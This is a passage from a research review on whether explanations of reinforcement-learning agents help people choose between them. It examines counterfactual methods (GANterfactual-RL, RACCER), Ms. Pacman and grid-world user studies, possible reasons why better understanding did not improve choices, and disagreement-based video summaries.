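Towers and colleagues tested only one game, so it is unclear whether this would help people identify goals in other environments. They also tested only one version of each explanation. A different saliency method or a clearer chart might change the order of the three lower-ranked explanations, whose results were much closer to one another than to those of the clips. Some participants said the instructions or explanations confused them, the study had no attention checks after the opening questions, and the agents were sometimes bad at pursuing their own goals.

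## Do counterfactual explanations help people choose an agent for a task?

Unlike reward bars, counterfactual explanations work on agents that developers have already trained. The earlier scene with the missing ghost was one such explanation, and it suggested that the agent had taken a detour to avoid the ghost.

Two user studies have tested whether counterfactual explanations help people choose between agents. Huber and colleagues used their Ms. Pacman agents, and Gajcin and Dusparic (*RACCER*, 2023) used agents in a small grid world. In both studies, the people who understood the agents best were no better at choosing between them.

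### How GANterfactual-RL alters a frame

Huber and colleagues' method, GANterfactual-RL, takes a state $s$ and an action $a'$ that the agent did not choose, and produces a state $s'$ that should make the agent choose $a'$ while differing from $s$ as little as possible.

They treat this as a translation problem. Image-translation networks can turn a picture of a horse into a picture of a zebra and leave the background alone. For a game-playing agent, all the states in which it goes left form one group, all the states in which it goes right form another, and so on for each action $a_i$:

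$$A_i = \{\, s \in S \mid \pi(s) = a_i \,\}$$

Moving a state from the "left" group to the "right" group should then change whatever makes the agent go left and keep everything else.

The researchers collected states by letting each agent play, replacing about a fifth of its moves with random ones so that it reached a wider range of situations. They recorded each state with the action the agent chose, discarded the states with random moves, removed duplicates and dropped some of the states with common actions. This reduced the 400,000 states per agent to 230,450 for the blue-ghost agent and 40,580 for the fear-ghosts agent.

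They then trained StarGAN, an existing design that handles many groups at once. It has two networks. The generator $G(s,a')$ takes a frame and a target action and produces an altered frame. The discriminator scores how real each frame looks, $D_{src}$, and estimates the probability of each action the agent might take there, $D_{cls}$. Training uses three losses, which are numbers it pushes up or down.

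The adversarial loss makes altered frames look like real ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_{s}[D_{src}(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}[D_{src}(G(s,a'))] - \lambda_{gp}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}}\bigl[(\lVert \nabla_{\hat{s}} D_{src}(\hat{s}) \rVert_2 - 1)^2\bigr]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The discriminator learns to increase this loss by scoring real frames high and altered frames low, while the generator learns to reduce it by producing frames that score higher. The last term keeps training stable by limiting how sharply the scores change between frames. In that term, $\hat{s}$ is a blend of a real frame and an altered one.

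The classification loss makes altered frames belong to the right group. It has one part for each network:

$$\mathcal{L}^{a}_{cls} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}[-\log D_{cls}(a \mid s)] \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}^{a'}_{cls} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}[-\log D_{cls}(a' \mid G(s,a'))]$$

The first part trains the discriminator to predict which action the agent takes in real frames. The second trains the generator to produce frames that the discriminator assigns to the target action. If the discriminator gives that action a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.3.

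The reconstruction loss keeps the change small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,a'}\bigl[\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a) \rVert_1\bigr]$$

The generator translates a frame to the target action and back, and the loss is the difference between the result and the original frame. If it moved some pills unnecessarily in the first translation, it would have to restore them all in the second to keep the loss low.

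Each network minimises its own total. With the weights that Huber and colleagues chose, the totals are:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \mathcal{L}^{a}_{cls} - \mathcal{L}_{adv} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}^{a'}_{cls} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{rec}$$

They also set $\lambda_{gp}$, the weight of the last term in the adversarial loss, to 10.

The agent influences training only through the recorded states, from which the discriminator learns to imitate the agent's decisions. The method therefore works on any agent, whatever its inner workings. But the generator can also produce a frame that passes the discriminator without changing what the real agent would do.

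### Half the altered frames were wrong

To find out how often that happens, Huber and colleagues fed the altered frames back to the agents. *Validity* is the share of frames in which the agent does take the target action:

$$\text{validity} = \frac{\text{altered frames that produce the target action}}{\text{all altered frames}}$$

They compared their method with the one Olson and colleagues had used in Space Invaders, and measured the share of pixel values each method left unchanged.

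| Agent | Validity, new method | Validity, earlier method | Unchanged pixels, new | Unchanged pixels, earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% |
| Power-pill | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
| Fear-ghosts | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% |

These agents had five actions, so a method that ignored the target would be right about 20% of the time. The earlier method did no better than that for two of the three agents. The new method clearly did better, partly because the researchers chose the states carefully. When they skipped the cleaning steps for the blue-ghost agent, validity fell from 59% to 45%.

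Even so, in nearly half the new frames, the agent would not take the action the frame was meant to produce, such as going right. As in Space Invaders, the test was somewhat harsh because the agents received the same frame four times.

### The Ms. Pacman study

Huber and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into three groups of 30. One group saw no counterfactuals, one saw frames from the earlier method, and one saw frames from the new method. Everyone first played Ms. Pacman and passed a quiz on its rules.

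For each of the three agents, participants saw five still frames and the action the agent took in each. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had picked the frames from 50 games. The counterfactual groups also had a slider under each frame. Moving it to the right gradually blended the original into the altered frame, and a label gave the action the agent would supposedly take there. The researchers used only target actions that have an effect in the maze, such as turning round in a corridor, because the game ignores moves into walls.

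If these frames were typical, about seven of the 15 that each person in the new-method group saw were wrong about the agent.

In the understanding task, participants chose up to two objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy from a list of six: Pacman, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. They earned one point per agent if they chose the object its reward function focused on and no other, except that they could also choose Pacman, since every agent relies on its own position. The maximum score for the three agents was 3, and choosing one object other than Pacman at random each time would average 0.6.

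They then compared the agents in pairs, and could see the frames, the explanations and their own earlier descriptions of each agent. For each pair, they chose one agent to play for points and one to survive for as long as possible. The survival question for the blue-ghost and power-pill agents did not count, which left five scored choices. Guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

Participants earned $5, plus 10 cents for each point in the understanding task and 5 cents for each correct choice.

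### People understood more but chose no better

| | No counterfactuals | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants after exclusions | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| Mean understanding score (out of 3) | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.65 |

Huber and colleagues predicted, in a registration made in advance, that the new frames would be more useful than the earlier ones or no frames, and that the earlier ones would be worse than no frames because so many were wrong. They used one-tailed tests, which test for a difference only in the predicted direction. A p-value near 0 supports the prediction, and one near 1 means the results went in the opposite direction.

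| Prediction | Understanding | Choice of agent | Satisfaction, understanding task | Satisfaction, choice task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method beats none | 0.001 | 0.852 | 0.996 | 0.967 |
| New method beats earlier | 0.038 | 0.876 | 0.546 | 0.934 |
| None beats earlier method | 0.953 | 0.536 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

The new explanations improved understanding by a good margin. A randomly chosen person who saw them would outscore a randomly chosen person from the group without counterfactuals about 74% of the time, counting ties as half.

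The groups did not differ significantly in choosing agents. The p-values of 0.852 and 0.876 show that the new-method group ranked slightly below the others, but chance could explain the difference. A rough calculation from the first p-value suggests that a benefit of more than a quarter of a standard deviation is unlikely, so the study, though small, is reasonable evidence against a large improvement.

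The new frames did not make people more satisfied either. The p-value of 0.996 suggests that they made people less satisfied, since a test for *lower* satisfaction would have given roughly 0.004. Huber and colleagues report significantly lower satisfaction only for the earlier method, but satisfaction seems to have been significantly lower with both. They suspect that the frames took effort to interpret and that visual flaws put people off. One participant in the new-method group wrote that "they would have worked better if there were fewer or no artifacts".

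Huber's later dissertation, *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), covers this study and the two on saliency maps and reward bars. Huber credits global explanations with contributing to appropriate trust, but leaves local explanations that do so to future work.

### How solid is the gain in understanding?

The exclusions are the main reason for doubt. Huber and colleagues removed people who never looked at a counterfactual, wrote nonsense or finished much faster than average. Only people in the counterfactual groups could fail the first check, so an inattentive person who would have been removed from one of those groups could have stayed in the group without counterfactuals. The new-method group lost seven of its 30 members, and the group without counterfactuals lost none.

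If all seven had stayed and scored 0, the new-method group's average would have fallen from 1.65 to 1.27. That is still well above the 0.80 average of people who saw no counterfactuals, but barely above the 1.18 of people who saw the earlier ones. We can therefore be fairly confident that the new method is better than no counterfactuals, but not that it is better than the earlier method. The evidence that it improves on the earlier method was already weaker, because the p-value of 0.038 would not be significant after the usual correction for three comparisons.

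The same problem makes the result on choice more convincing. Removing inattentive people from the counterfactual groups should have helped those groups in both tasks, yet they chose no better.

The new-method group also had only 23 people, fewer than the 28 the researchers had calculated they needed. But with 30 people in the comparison group, the study still had close to an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the planned size. The new-method group also had the most positive attitude to AI and the smallest share of women (26%, compared with 40% in the group without counterfactuals).

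Huber and colleagues also say that even the earlier method's frames improved understanding. But they had predicted the reverse and used a one-tailed test, which can't confirm a difference in the direction opposite to the prediction. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.09. The average rose from 0.80 to 1.18, so the claim may be true, but the study doesn't establish it.

The score measures only part of understanding a strategy. Participants earned a point for naming the object that mattered, and they could do this by noticing which object kept changing. They didn't have to say whether the agent sought it out or avoided it. For example, "ghosts" was the right answer for the fear-ghosts agent even if the participant thought the agent was chasing ghosts.

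Huber and colleagues compare their result with those of the two earlier studies. Participants scored 37% of the maximum for understanding with saliency maps, 50% with Huber and colleagues' counterfactuals, and 60% with reward bars. (An average of 1.65 out of 3 is actually 55%.) The ranking is only a loose guide because the tests were different. Guessing would have been right a third of the time in the reward-bar study, more often than in this one.

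### RACCER looks for states the agent can reach

Gajcin and Dusparic object to judging a counterfactual by how similar it looks to the original state. Two states may differ by a single square and still be many moves apart, for instance if a wall separates them. The altered state may also be one the agent would never reach. Their example is an agent that needs a key to open a door and prefers the blue key. Saying that it would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key first is misleading, because it wouldn't have picked up the red key.

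Their method, RACCER, therefore searches for a sequence of actions $A$ that leads from the current state $s$ to a state $s'$ in which the agent would choose $a'$. It scores each sequence on three properties, all of which should be low:

$$R = \text{length of } A \qquad F = 1 - \prod_{a \in A} P(a) \qquad S = 1 - P\bigl[\pi(s') = a'\bigr]$$

$R$ measures how far away the new state is. $P(a)$ is the probability that the agent would take action $a$ at that point, which the method works out from the Q-values, so $F$ is low if the agent might well take this route by itself. $S$ is low if the sequence reliably leads to the target action even though the environment is partly random. The method estimates this by running the sequence 10 times. The total is a weighted sum, with equal weights in the experiments:

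$$L = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S$$

Suppose one route takes two moves, which the agent would make with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and reaches the target action in 9 of 10 runs. If $R$ is the number of moves divided by a maximum of 20, the route's total is 0.10 + 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.48. Another route takes one move, which the agent would make with a probability of only 0.1, and reaches the target action in 5 of 10 runs. Its total is 0.05 + 0.90 + 0.50 = 1.45, so RACCER selects the longer route, which has the lower total.

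The program can't try every sequence because there are too many. Instead, it grows a tree in which every branch is an action, and in each of 300 rounds it extends a branch that either looks promising or has been tried only a few times. At the end, it keeps only the states in which the agent would choose $a'$ and shows the user the best of them.

That last step guarantees that every counterfactual is valid. In the grid world that Gajcin and Dusparic used for their user study, only 58% of GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals were valid, and 24% of its states broke the rules of the game. RACCER's states all followed the rules, but it found a counterfactual in only about 75% of cases. In most of the remaining cases, a well-trained agent would never take the target action.

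### The dragon study

In the five-by-five grid world, an agent has to shoot a dragon, which it can do only from the same row or column with nothing in between. Trees and walls can stand in the middle column and may grow back after the agent chops them down. Agent A takes longer routes to avoid the penalty for chopping down walls, while agent B chops through them to finish sooner. Their training differed only in that penalty, which was 5 points for one agent and 1 point for the other (Gajcin, 2025, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*).

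Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people, of whom 121 passed the attention checks. For each agent, participants studied 10 states, each with two counterfactuals, one in which the agent would chop and one in which it would shoot. They then predicted the agent's action in 10 new states without explanations.

After seeing both agents, participants said which one they would choose to keep costs low, regardless of time, and which they would choose to finish quickly, regardless of cost.

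| | GANterfactual-RL (58 people) | RACCER (63 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the agent's action | 70.9% | 76.2% | 0.0185 |
| Correct choices of agent | 58.6% | 53.2% | 0.6509 |

People who saw RACCER's counterfactuals chose the right agent slightly less often, though the difference could easily be due to chance. They did predict the agents' actions better, and they rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and complete.

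Neither group did clearly better than guessing. The percentages correspond to 68 correct answers out of 116 and 67 out of 126, but each person's two answers are not independent. Someone who knows that A is cheap and B is fast will get both questions right, and someone who mixes up the agents will get both wrong. Two answers from the same person therefore provide little more information than one, and a group of 58 people who all guessed could easily average anything from 37% to 63%.

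Those are poor results for such a simple choice. There were only two agents, the questions named exactly how they differed, and participants didn't need to know how a strategy affects the score. They had also just predicted most of the agents' moves correctly.

The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind of counterfactual improved or worsened people's choices. It shows only that RACCER had no clear advantage over GANterfactual-RL. The comparison may also have favored GANterfactual-RL, because the researchers left out states for which the counterfactuals were unrealistic. Even so, the study weakens one possible explanation for the Ms. Pacman result, that half the frames were wrong, because RACCER's counterfactuals were all valid and people still chose little better than chance.

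### Work since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the choice task with counterfactual states. Towers and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation in 2025, but none was a counterfactual state, and their participants identified goals instead of choosing agents.

Gajcin also tested *semifactual* explanations, which show a different situation in which the agent would have done the same thing. For example, more rain would not have made the tomatoes any heavier. Users rated these explanations highly, but the explanations had no significant effect on users' understanding of the agent compared with an existing method. This second study did not test whether the explanations helped users choose between agents.

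*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. When a user expected a different action, its method generates an earlier state that would have led the agent to take that action. Participants who saw these states were significantly better at identifying what in the environment had caused the agent to fail, and they trusted the agent more. However, finding the cause of a failure is closer to spotting a defect than to choosing an agent, and higher trust is not necessarily better calibrated.

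Other work has tried to make the methods practical. RACCER's original tree search is too slow for larger environments. Gajcin found that it could take up to an hour to produce one counterfactual in simulated highway driving and farming, so she developed faster versions that improve a set of candidate sequences over many generations. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) put these versions and GANterfactual-RL in a software library and tested them on an agent that moves rental bikes between five stations. All of RACCER's counterfactuals were plausible, compared with 82% for GANterfactual-RL, which could produce impossible states such as a station with more bikes than it can hold. But RACCER's fastest version took 35 seconds per explanation, while GANterfactual-RL took less than a millisecond once it had been trained for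 many hours.

Gajcin and colleagues cite the dragon study as evidence that counterfactuals can support decision-making. In that study, counterfactuals helped people predict an agent's actions, which shows better understanding, but the only test of a decision showed no improvement. Gajcin and colleagues did not test their own library with users, and they call for studies of whether counterfactuals help people make real decisions.

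## Why did better understanding not lead to better choices?

To choose an agent for a task, a person has to understand each agent's strategy, predict what it will achieve in the environment, compare the predictions with the task, and act on the comparison. In Ms. Pacman, they might realise that one agent runs from ghosts while another hunts blue ghosts. They then have to predict that the first will survive for a long time but score little, after which the choice is easy.

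An explanation of an agent's decisions helps mainly with grasping the strategy. How well an agent does a task also depends on the game:

$$V(\pi, \text{task}) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t r_{\text{task}}(s_t, a_t)\Bigr] \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t) \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the value of each action for the task, such as the points it earns, and $P$ describes how the game responds to each action. Viewers can learn about the policy $\pi$ from counterfactual frames, but they must already know $r_{\text{task}}$ and $P$. They can't tell from five still frames how long an agent's games last or how quickly it collects points.

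### Does surviving longer mean more points?

Huber and colleagues think their participants chose poorly because they lacked the expertise in the game to judge which strategy suited the goal. They argue that people often assume an agent that survives longer will collect more points. That would be true if all the agents earned points at a similar rate. But the fear-ghosts agent survives about nine times as long as the blue-ghost agent and earns points about 20 times more slowly, so it collects fewer points overall.

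Participants had played the game and passed a quiz on its basic rules, such as when ghosts turn blue. But someone can know these rules and still have no idea how many blue ghosts an agent will eat before it dies.

Huber and colleagues did not ask participants whether they held this belief, so their explanation is a hypothesis. Three of the five scored choices were about points, and two were about whether the fear-ghosts agent or another agent would survive longer.

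Suppose someone reads all three strategies correctly but believes that longer survival means more points. They choose the fear-ghosts agent in both survival questions, which is right, and in both points questions, which is wrong. The last question is whether the blue-ghost or the power-pill agent scores more. These two survive about equally long, so the person has to guess. Their expected total is 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.5 out of 5, the same as for someone who guesses every answer.

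| What the person knows or believes | Survival (2 questions) | Points, with fear-ghosts agent (2) | Points, other pair (1) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| The strategies only | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| The strategies, and that longer survival means more points | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| The strategies and what each one earns | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Ignorance about points would not cancel the benefit of understanding the strategies, since a person who guesses only on the points questions can still expect to score 3.5. But the false belief that survival and points go together can cancel it completely, because anyone who holds it will choose the same agent for both goals. For the two pairs that include the fear-ghosts agent, one of those answers is always right and the other wrong, even if the person has the strategies backwards.

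Huber and colleagues could check this with their existing data. If the belief is common, many people will have named the same agent for both goals, and each of those people will have a total of 2 or 3. People who guess get one of those totals only about 63% of the time. The published results combine each person's five choices into one total and compare only the groups.

The dragon study is a problem for this explanation, because its participants needed almost no knowledge of the game but still chose little better than chance. Some may have decided that one agent was better overall and picked it for both low cost and speed, which would get them one right answer out of two, the same as guessing would on average.

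### What an explanation of a model leaves out

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that explanations depend on the user's own knowledge. It studies classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories, and distinguishes between the model's prediction, the right answer, and the model's mistakes. It proves that once people can see the prediction, an explanation that comes only from the model cannot improve their understanding of the right answer or of the model's mistakes unless they bring some knowledge of the task.

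The proof relies on the fact that the explanation $E$ depends only on the model $g$ and the case $X$. It therefore adds no information about the right answer $Y$:

$$P(Y \mid X, g, E) = P(Y \mid X, g)$$

Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who has to sort texts by topic but understands no human language. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates this string with sports, but can't tell whether that association is correct.

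A similar argument applies to agents, even though they are not classifiers. A counterfactual frame can show that an agent reacts to ghosts, but the viewer has to know how valuable that reaction is. This may also be why explanations work better for finding defects. Chen and colleagues note that explanations help developers debug a model because the developers already know the right answers. Similarly, participants in the Space Invaders study presumably knew that an agent should see its own ship.

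This argument doesn't apply to explanations that include results. A clip of an agent eating four blue ghosts in a row shows some of the points its strategy earns, which could be one reason policy summaries helped people pick the higher-scoring agent.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's age and education, a simulated AI's prediction, and which of the two features had mattered more to that prediction. When the researchers hid the names of the features, people agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% when they could see the names and use what they knew.

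Seventy people in the group that saw the names believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with the AI 91% of the time when its prediction and explanation both fitted these beliefs. Agreement fell to 84% when the AI made the same predictions but highlighted age, and to 25% or less when the prediction itself went against their beliefs. The explanation therefore affected agreement far less than whether the prediction matched what people already believed. The experiment measured only agreement, so it doesn't show whether people decided well. But if people have equally firm ideas about good play, a few altered frames may not change their choice of agent.

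### Could the study have missed a benefit?

The Ms. Pacman study compared 23 people who saw the new counterfactuals with 30 who saw none, and each person's score came from only five choices between two agents. If everyone had guessed, individual scores would have had a standard deviation of about 1.1, and the difference between the group averages would have had a standard error of about 0.3. The counterfactual group would therefore have needed to average roughly 0.5 points higher for a significant result.

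The size of the lead we should expect depends on what participants knew about the game. The new counterfactuals raised the understanding score by 0.85 out of 3, or 28 percentage points. As a rough approximation, suppose this means that an additional 28% of participants understood the strategies:

- If they also knew what each strategy earns, each would gain 2.5 points over guessing, and the group's average would rise by about 0.7.
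- If they had no idea about points, each would gain 1 point, and the average would rise by about 0.28.
- If they believed that longer survival means more points, the average would not rise at all.

The study had a good chance of detecting a rise of 0.7 but not one of 0.28. Because the counterfactual group ranked slightly below the group without explanations, a rise of 0.7 is very unlikely and even one of 0.28 is doubtful.

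### Were the frames at fault?

About half of the altered frames would not have made the agent take the action on the label. These errors could harm choice more than understanding, because a frame that is wrong about how an agent reacts to a ghost still draws attention to ghosts, and naming the right object was enough to earn a point for understanding. Someone who thought that the fear-ghosts agent chases ghosts could get that point and then reject the agent when the goal is survival.

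Misleading frames could therefore raise understanding scores without improving choices. If they were the main problem, people should choose better when they see only valid frames. Researchers could easily screen out the invalid ones by feeding each frame back to the agent before showing it to anyone. The dragon study, in which all of RACCER's counterfactuals were valid, already counts against this explanation.

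### Do people use explanations when they don't have to?

Another possibility is that people study explanations only when a task forces them to. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 24 photos of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients in each meal, and it was right 75% of the time. The explanation was either four photos of meals that the AI classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Participants who received explanations saw one kind in the first half of the session and the other in the second.

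In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with explanations.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
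| **Judging the meal with the AI's help** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

The results of the prediction task did not indicate that one explanation would help people catch more of the AI's mistakes. People's preferences also reversed between the tasks, and those who made real decisions preferred the explanation that left them more likely to follow wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

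Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict an AI's decision, but can judge a meal without doing so. Participants in the prediction task found the ingredient lists more demanding than the similar meals. The researchers suspect that people who saw these lists while judging meals followed the AI's advice rather than make the effort to check the lists. When 11 other people judged meals while thinking aloud, eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as participants in the prediction task had. Having to talk may have made them engage with the explanations.

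People made correct judgments 68% of the time when they saw only the AI's recommendation, and 74% of the time when they also saw an explanation. However, they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI.

The Ms. Pacman study may have had a similar problem. Participants had to examine the frames to describe an agent's strategy, but could choose an agent from a general impression. All three groups spent about the same time on the two main tasks, even though two groups had additional frames to look at. This is weak evidence, partly because Huber and colleagues excluded people who finished unusually fast. Participants had also done most of the work by the time they chose, and could see their own description of each agent.

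*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), a small study of experienced gamers working with an agent, offers little support for the idea that mental effort is the main obstacle. Explanations did not significantly change the gamers' cognitive load. Their average score was 114 with explanations and 125 without, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.136). Scores rose faster from session to session with explanations, but this could also be chance (p = 0.087). Only 24 people received explanations, and their task did not involve choosing an agent.

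### Predicting, trusting and deciding

Other studies confirm that people can get better at predicting an agent, or come to trust it more, without getting better at using it. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) asked 231 people to predict the next moves of a simulated car on a highway. Everyone received an explanation of the same policy, as a decision tree, a program, a paragraph of text or a simplified text. People predicted the car's moves significantly better with the tree than with either text, but rated the simplified text more useful than the tree.

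The best format also depended on the user. People with little experience of computer science did relatively better with the simplified text, and one participant called the program "functionally useless". Participants who first saw a video of the car crashing had a worse attitude to the agent than those who first saw the same policy reach the finish line, but they predicted its moves no less accurately. If such attitudes guide people's choices, someone may reject an agent they understand well. The study didn't test this, because nobody had to choose between agents.

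In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) had 286 people answer commonsense questions about imaginary people, with suggestions from a virtual agent. Seven groups each saw a different kind of explanation, and an eighth saw none. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, trust or how often they followed the agent's suggestions. People who rated the agent as more explainable tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.56), but they were only slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.15).

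Most participants probably had the everyday knowledge these questions required, yet explanations did not make them more accurate. This suggests that missing knowledge is not the only obstacle. But Silva and colleagues told participants that a new agent answered each question, so nobody could use the explanations to learn about a single agent across questions. Each group also had only about 36 people, too few to rule out modest effects.

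### Does knowing the subject help?

Researchers have studied this question much more for AI advice than for choosing agents. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 25 papers whose participants had different levels of experience in the field, more than it lists for any other personal characteristic. Studies of appropriate reliance have paid less attention to experience, and Raees and Papangelis note that these studies often do not relate people's reliance to their expertise or to task difficulty.

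Recent results are mixed. In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who already knew something about a claim relied more on their own knowledge, but they agreed with the AI about as often as people who knew nothing. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people whether they could solve each problem themselves. Those who said they couldn't did much better when they saw the language model's reasoning, or arguments for and against its answer, than when they saw only the answer.

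Chen and colleagues' proof does not rule this out, even though these users knew little about the problem, because it covers only explanations that tell people about the model and nothing else. A language model's explanation can also contain facts and reasoning about the problem itself. An explanation of a Ms. Pacman agent could likewise add that an agent that avoids ghosts survives for a long time but misses the 3,000 points for eating four blue ghosts in a row.

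### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The belief about survival best explains the Ms. Pacman result, because it would make understanding irrelevant to the score. However, nobody has measured how common it is. Each possible obstacle implies a different pattern of mistakes and a different remedy:

| Possible obstacle | What the mistakes should look like | What should improve choices |
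|---|---|---|
| People don't know what each strategy earns | Guesses on the points questions | A lesson about the game |
| People think survival brings points | The same agent chosen for both goals | Evidence that a cautious player can score less |
| Altered frames are wrong about the agent | Agents that hunt and flee confused | Only frames that pass the validity check |
| People avoid the effort | Choices based on a general impression | A task that makes people use the frames before they choose |
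| The study was too small | No special pattern | Nothing new, but a larger study would find a benefit |

Researchers could teach half of the participants about the game before they see the agents. They might watch a cautious and a bold human player with the score visible, which would show how strategies earn points without revealing the agents' results. Half of each group would then see counterfactuals. If a lack of game knowledge is the obstacle, counterfactuals should improve choices among people who were taught the game and do little for the others. If counterfactuals help neither group, teaching the game is not enough.

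*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) is a useful model for such a lesson. Its explanations teach concepts people can apply in other situations, and it compares them with no explanations and with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. A similar comparison in Ms. Pacman would show whether people benefit from the lesson's content or just from spending more time on the game.

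Participants should also predict each agent's score and survival time. If someone chooses the fear-ghosts agent for points after predicting that it will score the most, the mistake is in the prediction. If they predict the scores correctly but still choose the wrong agent, the mistake is in how they get from predictions to a choice. Asking for predictions may make people think harder, so half of the participants should choose first and predict afterwards. If those who predict first choose much better, lack of effort was probably part of the problem.

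## Does it help to show how two agents differ?

Someone choosing between two agents needs to know where they differ and whether the difference matters for the task. Separate summaries don't show this well, partly because two good agents may act alike in the moments that HIGHLIGHTS selects. Amitai and Amir point out that summaries of different moments are also hard to compare. If one summary shows a frog crossing a busy road and the other shows a frog jumping between logs, the viewer can't tell what either agent would have done in the other's situation.

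Their alternative, DISAGREEMENTS, puts both agents in the same state and shows what happens when they go separate ways.

### From a disagreement to a clip

A disagreement is any state in which the two policies choose different actions, $\pi_1(s) \neq \pi_2(s)$. Most games have too many states to check them all, so a program looks for disagreements during play:

1. One agent, the leader, plays the game. At every step, the program checks what the second agent would do in the same state.
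2. If the actions differ, the second agent plays a few steps its own way, and the program records where it ends up. The program then restores the game to the point of disagreement, and the leader continues.
3. After 10 games, the program scores each disagreement by how much better off one agent ended up than the other.
4. It makes a video of the five highest-scoring disagreements, skipping any that are too similar. For instance, two clips may not start or end in the same state.

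For the score in step 3, the program needs to know how good each end state is. It uses each agent's highest Q-value there as an estimate, after dividing all of that agent's Q-values by the largest one, because agents with different reward functions may use different scales. It then adds the leader's estimate $V^L$ and the second agent's estimate $V^D$:

$$V(s) = V^{L}(s) + V^{D}(s) \qquad\qquad \text{score} = \bigl|\,V(s_L) - V(s_D)\,\bigr|$$

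Here $s_L$ is the state the leader reaches and $s_D$ is the state the second agent reaches. Amitai and Amir also considered scoring the disagreement itself by how strongly each agent prefers its own action to the other's. But two agents can disagree strongly and then reach the same state a few steps later, with almost no effect on the rest of the game.

Two disagreements with invented values show what the score picks out:

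| Invented example | Leader's end state | Second agent's end state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent is better | 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The agents want different things | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | 0 |

In each sum, the first number is the leader's estimate and the second is the other agent's. The score is high when both agents rate the same end state higher, as one would expect if they differ only in skill. If the agents have different goals, each may rate its own end state higher, and the estimates cancel out. The second disagreement would never appear in the video, even though someone choosing between two strategies needs to see it.

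### Frogger players and highway drivers

Amitai and Amir first tested the method with three agents that played Frogger. The expert averaged 110,000 points, an agent with half as much training averaged 50,000, and an agent that was worse at seeing oncoming cars averaged 55,000. The 74 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, tried to pick the better agent in all three pairs and earned 10 cents for each correct choice. One group saw a HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent. The other group saw two disagreement videos per pair, which showed both agents at once, with a different agent as leader in each video.

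The group with disagreement videos did better on every pair. The effect sizes in the paper imply the following leads, because for right-or-wrong answers this measure equals the difference between the two success rates:

| Pair | Lead over HIGHLIGHTS | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and poor-sighted agent | 49 percentage points | < 0.001 |
| Expert and half-trained agent | 49 percentage points | < 0.001 |
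| Poor-sighted and half-trained agent | 24 percentage points | 0.018 |

The gap was 49 points, so at most 51% of the HIGHLIGHTS group can have recognised the expert. That is no better than guessing, even though the expert scored about twice as much as either alternative. Amitai and Amir attribute this to a single clip in which the expert hopped between logs. One participant called it "very indecisive".

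These are the largest gains so far from any explanation in a choice between working agents, but the contrast may not account for all of them. The disagreement videos ran more slowly, to make it easier to follow two frogs at once, and the HIGHLIGHTS group never saw the agents side by side. The result for the third pair is also less certain than its p-value suggests, because the two agents' average scores were only 5,000 points apart and Amitai and Amir calculated each average from just 10 games.

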